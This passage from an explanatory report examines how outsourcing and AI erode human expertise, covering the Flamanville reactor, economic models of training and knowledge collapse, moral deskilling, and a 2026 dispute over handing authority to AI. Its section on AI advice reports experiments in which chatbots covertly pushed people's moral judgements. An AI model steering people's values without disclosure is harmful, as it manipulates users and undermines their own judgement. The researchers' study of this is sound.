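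Some hospitals have taken a similar approach on a smaller scale by employing their own management consultants. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* recommends making these teams easier for other hospitals to find. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that hospitals with a larger share of managers in in-house consulting roles spent less on outside consultants. That would save money, but nobody has shown that the in-house teams do better work.

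### When contracting works

The equation for forgetting also supports contracting work out. Suppose ten hospitals each replace their records system once a decade. At Lockheed's rate of forgetting, a hospital that did the job itself would have less than 1% of its experience left by the next replacement. A contractor that worked for all ten would do one replacement a year and keep 61% of its experience from each job to the next. The hospitals might therefore lose nothing by outsourcing work they do too rarely to do well.

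Outside advice can also make an organisation more productive. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) uses Belgian tax records to compare firms that hired one of the ten largest strategy consultancies with similar firms that did not. Output per worker rose by an average of 3.6% over the following five years, and firms that had been less productive gained more. The firms chose whether to hire consultants, so those that were about to improve anyway may have been more likely to do so. Most also used consultants for a year or less, so a government department that brings them in every year may get less benefit and lose more skill.

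Contracting is safest when the buyer can measure the result and change supplier. A council can see whether a contractor has collected the bins, and several firms could take over the job. Results are much harder to measure when the contractor designs a tax system or advises on a merger, so the buyer needs a few people who have done such work recently. Overseeing contractors doesn't give them enough practice to stay competent, so one solution is to keep part of the work in-house. This also gives the buyer a cost to compare with the contractor's.

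Mazzucato and Collington suggest writing "learning by doing" into consulting contracts so that agency staff pick up the skills as the consultants work, according to Camden New Journal's *The Big Con*. But a consultancy loses business when its clients learn to manage without it, so an agency would have to check that its staff had learned, perhaps by having them do the next project themselves.

### Industrial commons

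A company can usually buy an ability back if other firms nearby still have it. Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School worried about every firm in a country giving up the same work. Their Harvard Business Review article *Restoring American Competitiveness* (2009) argued that a country's manufacturers depend on an industrial commons that no single company owns. If most manufacturers move production abroad, their suppliers lose customers and close or follow them. Engineers then stop training for the work, and a firm that stayed can no longer find the toolmakers it needs.

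Personal computers followed much the same path as the city's traffic lights. American companies first paid Asian contractors to put components on circuit boards, then to assemble whole computers, and eventually to design them. Pisano and Shih wrote that by 2009 Apple was the only American brand that had not moved its laptop design to Asia.

The loss can also spread to products that nobody had invented when the first companies left. As makers of consumer electronics moved to Asia, the manufacture of their rechargeable batteries moved too. When carmakers later wanted batteries for electric cars, most of the experienced battery makers were in Japan, South Korea and China. Amazon designed its Kindle e-reader in California, and a Massachusetts company made the electronic ink, but the expertise for making the screen was in Taiwan.

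Many economists object that countries benefit from specialising, and that American firms have done very well without factories. Nvidia, for example, designs the most valuable chips in the world and has never manufactured them. In their 2012 book *Producing Prosperity*, Pisano and Shih accept that this can work, depending on whether designers can describe a product fully without knowing how the factory will make it, and whether the manufacturing process has stopped changing much. Chip designers can work from a detailed set of rules that the manufacturer publishes. But when a new drug is made in living cells, a small change in the process can change the product, so a company that moves production elsewhere may lose the ability to invent the next drug.

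This test is sensible but easier to apply in hindsight. When American firms outsourced their circuit boards, making them looked like a separate and fairly routine part of the business.

### The reactor at Flamanville

France built most of its nuclear power stations in the 1970s and 1980s. Its state-controlled power company, EDF, started work on the last reactor of that generation in 1991 and did not start another until December 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy. EDF expected to finish the new reactor in 2012 for €3.3 billion, but connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. EDF put the cost at €13.2 billion excluding interest, about three and a half times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation.

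Grubler and Nemet report that the French project was already a year late and 20% over budget after one year of work. The reactor's designer, Areva, had blamed foreign partners for delays to a similar reactor in Finland, but could not do so in France. People began to suspect that French firms had lost critical skills since the early 1990s, even for routine work such as checking and documenting concrete.

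In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, investigated the project for EDF and the French government. He found several causes, including a general loss of skill in the industry.

| Cause | What went wrong | Would steady building have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost know-how | Builders made mistakes with concrete and steel reinforcement, and many welds were substandard | Yes, a great deal |
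| The design | Construction began before engineers had finished a new and very complicated design | Partly, since they could have changed the old design in stages |
| Regulation | France introduced stricter rules for high-pressure nuclear equipment in 2005 | Only by making it easier to adapt |
| Management | EDF set an unrealistic schedule and left it unclear who was in charge | Partly, since experienced managers might have noticed |

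The most expensive single mistake had more than one of these causes. EDF had decided to make the main steam pipes to such a high standard that the safety plans could assume they would never break. Better welders would have helped, but EDF had also failed to pass the standard on properly to the firms that made and welded the pipes. In 2019 the regulator ordered EDF to repair eight welds that were very hard to reach, which contributed to a further delay of about three years and €1.5 billion in extra costs.

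A Chinese project gives a rough idea of how much the long gap mattered. China was building many reactors when it started one of the same design at Taishan in 2009, which took nine years to finish. EDF had planned on about five years at Flamanville and took seventeen. If Taishan took four years longer than that plan because the design was difficult, about eight of Flamanville's twelve extra years had some other cause. Lost know-how probably caused several of these, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of regulation and management. The Chinese builders could also learn from what had gone wrong in Finland and France.

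EDF ran more than fifty reactors throughout this period. Its staff could still operate, supervise and repair them, so France kept getting electricity from them while the industry lost much of its ability to build new ones.

### How long recovery takes

The French nuclear industry relearned much of its lost expertise by building the Flamanville reactor, but at great expense. EDF also helped found a welding school in Normandy, which opened in 2022. American builders had a similar experience at the Vogtle power station in Georgia, where they finished two reactors seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. But the second reactor cost about 30% less than the first, according to the US Department of Energy.

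Skills rebuilt this way last only if people keep using them. When the second new Vogtle reactor began operating in 2024, no other large reactor was under construction in the United States, and thousands of newly experienced workers had to look for other jobs. To keep such skills from lapsing, some governments pay shipyards to keep building submarines slowly between major orders.

Bringing production back from abroad can be quicker when a company brings the experts too. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in May 2020 that it would build a factory in Arizona and start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Local unions denied there was a shortage and suspected the company of wanting cheaper labour. TSMC brought in technicians from Taiwan and sent hundreds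 of American engineers there for training. The factory was producing chips in quantity by the end of 2024, and its share of faulty chips was soon as low as at similar factories in Taiwan.

However, one factory does not rebuild an industrial commons. TSMC at first had to send chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects a chip to the rest of a computer. The project also depended on $6.6 billion in American subsidies and on TSMC, which had never stopped making advanced chips.

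### How far the comparison with AI goes

A hospital that lets AI make its diagnoses could lose its abilities in the same order as the city with the traffic lights. Its doctors would first become worse at diagnosing patients themselves, then less able to say what the software should do, and finally unable to tell whether a new version was better than the old one.

The comparison fails when the hospital wants its skills back. A contractor's experts are people whose clients pay them to practise every day, so the British government could hire programmers and TSMC could fly in technicians. Outsourcing to a specialist may even increase total human skill. But if the contractors use AI too, there may eventually be nobody with the skills left to hire.

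In other ways AI is a safer supplier than a contractor. Its skills aren't lost through retirement or between jobs, as long as someone keeps a copy and the computers to run it. It can explain its work to anyone who wants to learn, whereas a consultancy may prefer its clients to stay dependent. A hospital can also test an AI on a thousand old cases in an afternoon, which it couldn't do with a consulting firm. But someone at the hospital still has to choose the cases and know the right answers.

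## Whether markets pay enough to keep human expertise

A hospital that wants a doctor who can judge whether its diagnostic software is right has to train her and keep her in practice. It may decide not to, even when society would gain, because much of the benefit goes to others. She may take her skills to another hospital. Her ability to work without the software is valuable mainly when the software fails, and patients bear most of the harm from those failures. What she learns from difficult cases also helps doctors elsewhere, who pay her employer nothing for it.

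Economists have modelled all three problems. Most of their work on AI is theoretical, so it can show how markets might fail but not how often they do.

### Who pays for training

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguished general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful to only one. Suppose a firm spends £30,000 teaching a junior engineer to find faults in control software. If this makes her worth £10,000 a year more to every firm in the industry, her employer must raise her pay by that much or lose her, so it never gets its money back. Becker concluded that workers, not firms, would pay for general training, by accepting lower wages while they learned and earning more afterwards.

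On this account, poaching does not by itself lead to too little training, because the people who gain from training pay for it. Training falls short when they can't afford it. Employers also pay for more general training than Becker predicted. Loewenstein and Spletzer found in a survey of young Americans that employers often paid for outside courses and apprenticeships that seemed to teach general skills. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, attribute such spending to imperfect labour markets. If changing jobs is difficult, or pay rises more slowly than skill, an employer can keep part of the gain from training.

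### What spare expertise is worth

Keeping people who can take over from a machine is a kind of insurance. Suppose an electricity company can pay £2 million a year to keep a crew who can run the network by hand. Without the crew, a failure of the control software would cost the company an extra £20 million and its customers an extra £300 million. The value of the crew depends on how often the software fails.

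| Average per year | One failure in 50 years | One failure in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the crew | £2 million | £2 million |
| Losses the company avoids | £0.4 million | £0.1 million |
| Losses the company and its customers avoid | £6.4 million | £1.6 million |

If failures happen once every 50 years on average, the company saves money by disbanding the crew, but its customers would lose far more than it saves. If they happen once every 200 years, disbanding the crew is the right choice for everyone. The company can't easily tell which rate it faces, because it would probably go ten years without a failure in either case, with a chance of 82% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one.

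Managers may also leave before the failure happens. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an "augmentation trap", in which managers who look only a few years ahead knowingly let skills decline. Their accounts include the savings from AI but not the lost skill.

Better AI makes the crew less necessary and also harder to keep in practice. In the model in *Three Ceilings* (2026), people learn from the AI's failures and lose skill on work they leave to it. To stay equally skilled, they must handle at least this share of the work:

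h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If people learn from the AI's failures ten times as fast as their skill fades, they must handle half the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from AI.

That estimate is probably too high, because a radiologist who reads a scan herself presumably gets useful practice even when the AI would have been right. The required share would still rise as AI improved, unless people learned as much from checking a correct answer as from finding a mistake.

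### Beginners who pay with their work

Becker's trainees pay for their training by accepting lower wages, but wages can't fall below zero. Ide (2026) studies the consequences of that limit in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In his model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice learns an expert's tacit knowledge by working beside her and later becomes just as skilled.

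A place with a top expert is therefore worth a great deal, but novices have no savings to pay for one. Banks won't lend them the money, because a bank can't verify what a novice has learned or repossess it if she fails to repay. Novices can offer only their labour, and even at a wage of zero, the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide thinks this helps explain why junior investment bankers put up with 100-hour weeks, and why the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants.

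The economy grows because leading experts each train several novices while the least skilled experts train none, which spreads the best methods. If machines take over some of the novices' tasks, output rises at once because machines do them better, but each top expert needs fewer novices. The other novices go to work for less skilled experts, learn poorer methods and eventually pass those on. Every novice still has a job, so the problem would not show up in employment figures.

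If each working expert hires n novices, output grows by a factor of n^θ per period, where θ is higher when exceptional experts are less rare. In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces n from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period, and a period seems to last about ten years. His equations give these results:

| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
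|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

People are better off for nearly thirty years and worse off after that. At the example's discount rate of about 4% a year, the total value of present and future output falls by about 18%. Ide chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

Experts automate work that would have trained novices because they can't charge novices the full value of that training. If novices could borrow, they would pay experts enough to keep training them whenever the training was worth more than automation saved.

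Some evidence suggests that early mentors and workplaces matter as much as Ide supposes. He cites research in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. In another study, economists who graduated when jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years. But nobody has shown that AI is moving beginners to worse mentors. Junior hiring has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but the data don't show where the people affected went, and Ide has only press reports of graduates joining smaller firms.

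Automation could also increase the number of novices trained by giving experts time to run more projects. Suppose an expert runs two projects with three novices on each, and automation cuts the number to two per project. If she can now run four projects, she trains eight novices instead of six. Ide calls this the scale effect. It is strongest when machines are much better than novices and need little supervision, and when the remaining human work doesn't take up all the expert's time.

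Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of places for novices better than the scale effect. The scale effect may grow as AI improves, though an expert with very capable AI agents might run more projects and still need no novices. His main model also leaves out AI as a teacher. If novices can learn good methods from software, as customer-support workers seem to have done, they would lose less by working for a weaker expert.

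### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge that everyone can use, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case gains both kinds. She does it for her patient, but some of what she learns eventually reaches other doctors. If AI gives her good advice about each patient, she has less reason to make the effort, and less general knowledge reaches other doctors.

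General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. If X is the current stock of general knowledge, the next period's stock is:

X′ = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + L))

L is what current learning adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. X measures precision, so a higher X means smaller errors in people's picture of the world.

Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and L is 5. If X starts at 5, learning raises it to 10, and change in the world brings it back to 5, where it stays. If people start relying on AI and L drops to 1, X falls to 3.75, then to 3.22, and settles near 2.70. It stops falling because a smaller stock loses less to change.

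This calculation keeps L fixed at 1, but in the model L depends on X. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of a case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it, so the reward for effort is proportional to the chance that people's general knowledge is accurate enough. By their formula, that chance is 97% when X is 5, 90% when X is 2.70 and 25% when X is 0.1. As X falls, the reward for effort shrinks, so people learn less and X falls further.

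Whether X can fall to zero depends on how strongly people respond to the reward. Near zero, halving X reduces the learning needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity of effort is 4, people's effort also falls to a quarter. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain X, so X keeps shrinking. An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, since a 10% fall in the reward then cuts effort by more than a third.

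If the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it when AI is only moderately accurate. Once AI passes a critical level of accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero, however much the society started with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. If the elasticity is lower, general knowledge shrinks gradually as AI improves and approaches zero only as the AI's advice becomes almost perfect.

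In the model, people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators add random errors to its advice. If general knowledge had fallen too low, regulators would first suppress the advice completely so that people had to learn for themselves. Once general knowledge recovered, regulators would allow the advice again, with a permanent cap on its accuracy. No cap would be needed if AI was still less accurate than the best level.

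Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that governments could cap the accuracy of AI. No company wants to make its product worse, and a cap would need international agreement on how to measure and verify accuracy. They think limits within a single profession, or warnings like those on medicines, would be more feasible. A cap would also be hard to defend to patients, because some would get worse treatment now to protect knowledge that might not be in danger.

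### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, but in some fields it already does. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI systems also find new mathematical proofs.

Acemoglu and colleagues allow for such discoveries in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of "synthetic data" each period. If people learned nothing and AI added 1, X would settle at 2.70, as it did when people added 1. If AI added 5, X would stay at 5. With synthetic data, general knowledge can't fall to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to help most where computers can check the results, as in games and formal proofs.

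A society could therefore avoid knowledge collapse and still lose human competence. It might have excellent scientific databases but few people who can find mistakes in them. AI can also preserve outdated knowledge. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models that inherited facts from earlier models also kept facts that had since changed.

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older people, who often teach and maintain standards for the sake of their students, families or reputations. AI gives them much less reason to stop than it gives a beginner who only wants an answer. Robbins points out that even a small, steady contribution from them would keep X from reaching zero, just as synthetic data does.

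The mathematics supports Robbins, but a small contribution from older experts would not preserve much. If everyone else stopped learning and older experts added 0.1 per period, X would settle at about 0.95, down from 5. Older experts also need successors, and if today's beginners learn less, they will have less to teach when they are old.

The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge is also too strong for many tasks. A driver can follow satellite navigation without understanding maps, and someone using an AI agent that carries out a task itself may need even less knowledge. The assumption is more plausible for someone who has to judge whether an AI's advice makes sense.

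The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that people who get answers from AI stop adding to shared knowledge. But programmers may instead have moved their discussions somewhere less public.

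Kallel and El Louadi suggest that if the theory is right, AI's advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. AI's programming advice has improved a lot since Stack Overflow's decline. That is evidence against a rapid collapse, though a slow one could take decades to affect the AI. Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, so there is no good estimate of how close any profession is to the threshold.

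### Why firms might keep experts anyway

Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to be low for doctors, lawyers and engineers, who can lose lawsuits, licences or clients if they stop keeping up. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training can protect knowledge. The risk is greater in fields without such pressures, where people only want an answer and nobody checks how they got it.

Liability could also help skilled firms win business. When AI writes the reports, a client can't tell from a good report whether anyone at the firm would have noticed a mistake. Bauer (2026) argues in *Insuring the Fallback* that a firm can demonstrate its skill by promising to pay for mistakes it misses. Suppose AI gets 2% of jobs wrong. One firm's experts catch nine in ten of these mistakes, while a rival's staff catch four in ten. A promise to pay £100,000 for each missed mistake would cost the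 first firm an average of £200 per job and the rival £1,200. If the rival can't afford to match the promise, clients can take it as evidence of skill.

Insurance can undermine this. If both firms insure the whole risk, an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each of them £700 per job. The skilled firm would then be paying for its rival's mistakes, and the promise would no longer distinguish them. An insurer that inspected training records and emergency drills could charge the skilled firm less, which would restore its advantage and reward it for keeping its experts in practice.

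Bauer concludes that larger insurance policies make it easier to identify skilled firms only if insurers also check for skill. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from general liability policies in January 2026, while others now sell AI policies with eight-figure limits.

Nobody has tested Bauer's theory on real firms. It also assumes that clients can prove that a mistake happened and that the firm was responsible, and that the firm or its insurer can pay. If hundreds of firms used the same AI, one fault could produce more claims than their insurers could cover. Each firm might have kept enough experts to handle its own occasional mistakes, but not a failure that affected every firm at once.

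Firms may also keep work in human hands to attract good staff. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's model (*Managing the Human Fallback*, 2026), employers can't compete on pay, so workers prefer jobs that will make them more skilled. Workers' ability to change jobs can then encourage training, whereas in Becker's account it discourages training. Some employers already limit their staff's reliance on AI. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell, the oil company, requires early-career employees to define a problem themselves before using AI.

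Firms that offer training to attract talent have the strongest incentive to train workers who are already skilled, because further training adds most to what those workers can earn elsewhere. These firms may therefore give the best practice to the people who need it least, whereas a firm that wants a fallback for its AI has most reason to train its weakest workers. Even two identical firms may behave differently, with one training its staff and the other hiring people whose training someone else paid for.

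## Handing moral and civic judgement to AI

Some decisions need judgement as well as technical skill. A judge who knows the law on burglary perfectly must still decide whether a man who stole to pay for drugs should go to prison. She will have no way to test later whether she was right, and she has to justify the sentence to the people it affects. AI gives confident advice on such questions, and some people argue it should decide them.

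### Vallor's argument

In the 2010s the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people could lose moral skills much as Braverman's machinists lost theirs. She draws on Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a situation requires when no rule settles it. People acquire it by making decisions, answering for them and seeing how they affect others, so someone who leaves the decisions to a machine doesn't get the practice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on technology for managing emergencies, defines moral deskilling as the erosion of the skills and confidence that people need to act responsibly. Its example is automation that routinely takes over in the cases where judgement matters most.

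Vallor thinks technology can also improve moral skill. One of her examples is robots that look after elderly people. A daughter who cares for her father learns to be patient and to notice what he needs, and she would learn less if a robot did everything. But if she is exhausted, a robot that lifts him out of bed might help her keep caring for him well. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* quotes Vallor as saying that it is incoherent to be both human and against technology. However, she did not expect markets or current culture to favour the uses that build moral skill.

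### A judge with a recommended sentence

Suppose a court buys an AI that reads each case file and recommends a sentence. At first the judge reads the file too, and she departs from the recommendation in one case in five. The recommendations are usually sensible and the court is busy, so a few years later she reads only the summary and departs from the recommendation in one case in fifty. She now gets little practice at noticing details that matter, such as a disabled brother who depends on the defendant, or at weighing them against the harm to the victim. A new judge who has always had the software may never learn to do either.

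The court could use the same software to give her more practice:

| Stage | Use that removes practice | Use that adds practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The judge reads the AI's summary | The judge reads the file, then the AI lists what she may have missed |
| Choosing a sentence | The AI recommends one first | The judge writes down a provisional sentence first |
| Giving reasons | The AI drafts them | The judge drafts them and the AI argues for a different sentence |
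| Looking back | The court counts cases finished | The AI shows the judge where she treated similar cases differently |

The uses in the last column would give her better feedback than most judges get, but they would save little time. A court that bought the software to clear a backlog would have little reason to choose them.

A court might instead automate only its easy cases. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) suggests treating judgement as a limited resource, so a judge who leaves parking fines to AI might have more attention for burglaries. This could work well for an experienced judge, but it would be riskier for a new one if she learns to handle hard cases by deciding easy ones.

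In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that handing such decisions to AI degrades the dignity of both the defendant and the judge, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. On that view, the court should not delegate sentencing even if its judges kept all their skill.

### Jurors, councillors and voters

Charles Ess, who studies digital ethics, extends the argument to the civic virtues that people need to take part in democracy. Jurors practise them when they hear conflicting evidence and reach a verdict with strangers. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville described the American jury as a free public school for this reason. A local councillor learns to set a budget that will disappoint some residents, and then meets them in the street. A resident who reads a full planning report may notice omissions that she could not detect from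 a summary.

Reading the evidence may matter more than the discussion that follows. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries, in which ordinary people study a policy question together. Participants changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting alone than during the formal discussion. If AI did the reading for them, participants could still hold the discussion but might skip much of the thinking.

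Most people never sit on a jury or hold local office, so they have little of this practice to lose. AI might give them more, depending on which part of the work it takes over. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that takes over the job of a mediator. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them and returns the statement that wins this simulated election. Participants then criticise the statement and the system revises it.

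In tests, participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and were less divided afterwards. Participants still had to form opinions and criticise drafts, so the skill most at risk was the mediator's. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes going further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because human attention limits how much anyone can take part. That would let many more people's views count, but it would remove most of the practice people get in deliberating.

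Li and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried instead to improve people's own arguments. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as live facial recognition by the police. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasoning and how an opponent might see the issue. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The AI groups' discussions were 0.31 standard deviations better than the video groups' and 0.27 better than the writing groups'. The first figure means about 62% of the AI groups did better than the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed.

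The participants held these discussions without AI, so the result is evidence that they argued better unaided, at least a few minutes later. Li and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted a week. The same language model that had questioned the participants also scored the discussions, so its scores might favour the kind of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages.

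### How AI advice changes people's answers

In other experiments, researchers gave the AI a view to promote. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o, then judged the dilemma again. One version argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a pedestrian, and the other argued from the consequences for everyone's well-being.

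People moved towards the principles of the version they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 for consequences. Two weeks later, when they answered without AI, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. They judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. But in a second experiment, the shifts also affected people's views on public policy.

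Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to change some of their ratings without telling them. Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and reached 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they had not noticed its purpose.

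The chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, though, and such ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues say their checks ruled this out as the explanation. They also say the overall effect grew over the two weeks, from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.41. But the averages and spreads they report imply about 0.85 and 0.49, so it is doubtful that the effect grew.

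Questions with right answers make it easier to test how readily people accept wrong ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some participants could consult a chatbot but did not know that it gave wrong answers to some of the questions.

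In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference between these two conditions is large (Cohen's h of 0.81). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was often wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritically accepting a chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people rejected wrong advice far more often when they received immediate feedback and a reward for accuracy. Even then, people who got wrong advice were less accurate than people without a chatbot.

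Based on the figures from the first experiment, people would do better with the chatbot than without it if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, so accepting its answers could be a sensible habit for puzzles. Nobody can do the same calculation for prison sentences, because people disagree about which sentences are right.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A similar effect in a jury room would be serious, since a juror who is unsure of a defendant's guilt is supposed to acquit.

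### Influence is not the same as lost ability

None of these experiments shows moral deskilling. Someone who now cares more about consequences than rules has changed her mind, but she may judge as well as before. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may still be able to find the right one. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the writing on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual, and mentions one classroom study that did not assign students at random. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay in Scientific American from an applied ethics centre, argues that people will get worse at making judgements as they make fewer of them, but it offers no measurements.

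Repeated tests without AI could show a loss of judgement, but researchers would have to design them without assuming which moral view is correct. They could hide an important detail in a case file and record whether judges notice it. They could also give judges two cases that differ only in the defendant's name and compare the rulings, or have experienced colleagues rate the reasons for a sentence without knowing who wrote them. There seem to be no such studies.

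Moral judgement may also not be an ability that fades. In a 1958 essay, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked why it sounds absurd to say that someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong. People can forget Latin, but someone who no longer minds cruelty has stopped caring rather than forgotten something. Most people also get plenty of moral practice outside work, with family and friends.

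Ryle's point is a good reason to doubt that whole populations will forget how to be decent, but a weaker reason to doubt that specialised judgement will decline. A judge can care about justice as much as ever and still get worse at spotting the one page in a long file that should change the sentence. Moral deskilling therefore seems more likely in particular jobs than across a society, unless people also start asking AI how to treat their families and friends.

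### Better reasons and older kinds of delegation

AI might also judge better than people. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the case that an AI could combine more knowledge than any person can and reason consistently without getting tired. Wood and Rebera reply that practical judgement cannot be written down as rules, so machines lack it. But AI can learn unwritten habits from examples, as the customer-support software seems to have done.

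If AI gives people better reasons, they may become better judges themselves. Yang argues in *Against Moral Deference* that artificial moral agents need not undermine practical wisdom. But it is hard to tell when the reasons are better. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots argued from competing principles and both persuaded people, so persuading someone doesn't prove that an argument is good. One popular AI could also push millions of people in the same direction, whereas human advisers disagree with one another.

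Societies have always delegated some moral judgement. The Objective's *Towards AI-Assisted Morality* (2025) points out that culture and institutions already help make up for instincts that suit small tribes better than modern societies. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States decides who gets a donated kidney. In the early 2000s, people objected that the system might be unfair to older patients and ignore medical urgency. Patients, doctors and others debated it in public consultations, and the 20-year process led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors.

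The algorithm now weighs factors that doctors might otherwise weigh case by case, but people decided which factors it should use. They would lose practice at that too if they asked an AI to choose the factors. Delegating to a human expert is also more limited than delegating to AI. Wharton Executive Education points out that a human expert knows one field and sometimes admits doubt, while AI will answer confidently on almost anything at any hour.

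### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority AI should have. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

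Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

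Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

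Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not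 addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say publicly that AI should not govern, so they differ mainly over what that rules out. In public work, governing is hard to separate from completing a task. Recommending a criminal sentence, assessing a benefit claim and drafting a budget are all tasks, but together they make up much of what governments do. If AI did these tasks, a country could require an official to sign every decision and still have few officials who had recently made one themselves.

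## Manual skills kept as a backup for automated systems

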